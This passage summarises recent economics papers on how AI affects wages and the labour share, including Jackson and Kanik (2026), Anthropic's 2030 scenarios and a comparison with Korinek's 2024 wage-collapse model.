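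Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume that AI always needs people to build it. While firms are switching to AI in their model, the wages of the engineers and researchers who build it grow faster than output. The wages of people who neither help produce AI nor are replaced by it, such as nurses, keep pace with output. People whom AI can replace move to other tasks and earn less than before. Output grows enough for taxes on the winners to compensate the losers.

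For skilled workers, the most doubtful claim here is that the first group is secure. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the people who build AI may not stay irreplaceable for long. Restrepo's model no longer includes the assumption that they stay irreplaceable.

The paper on Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 also covers the case where firms can add as much capital as they want at a constant cost. All the gains from higher productivity then go to wages. Until capital has adjusted, its owners keep some of the gains, and in the most extreme scenario the labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030.

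Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 one in which wages collapse. The results differ because in the newer model AI takes over only cognitive tasks, and only some of them by 2030. Adding machines makes people's work more valuable as long as production still needs people, but not once machines can do everything.
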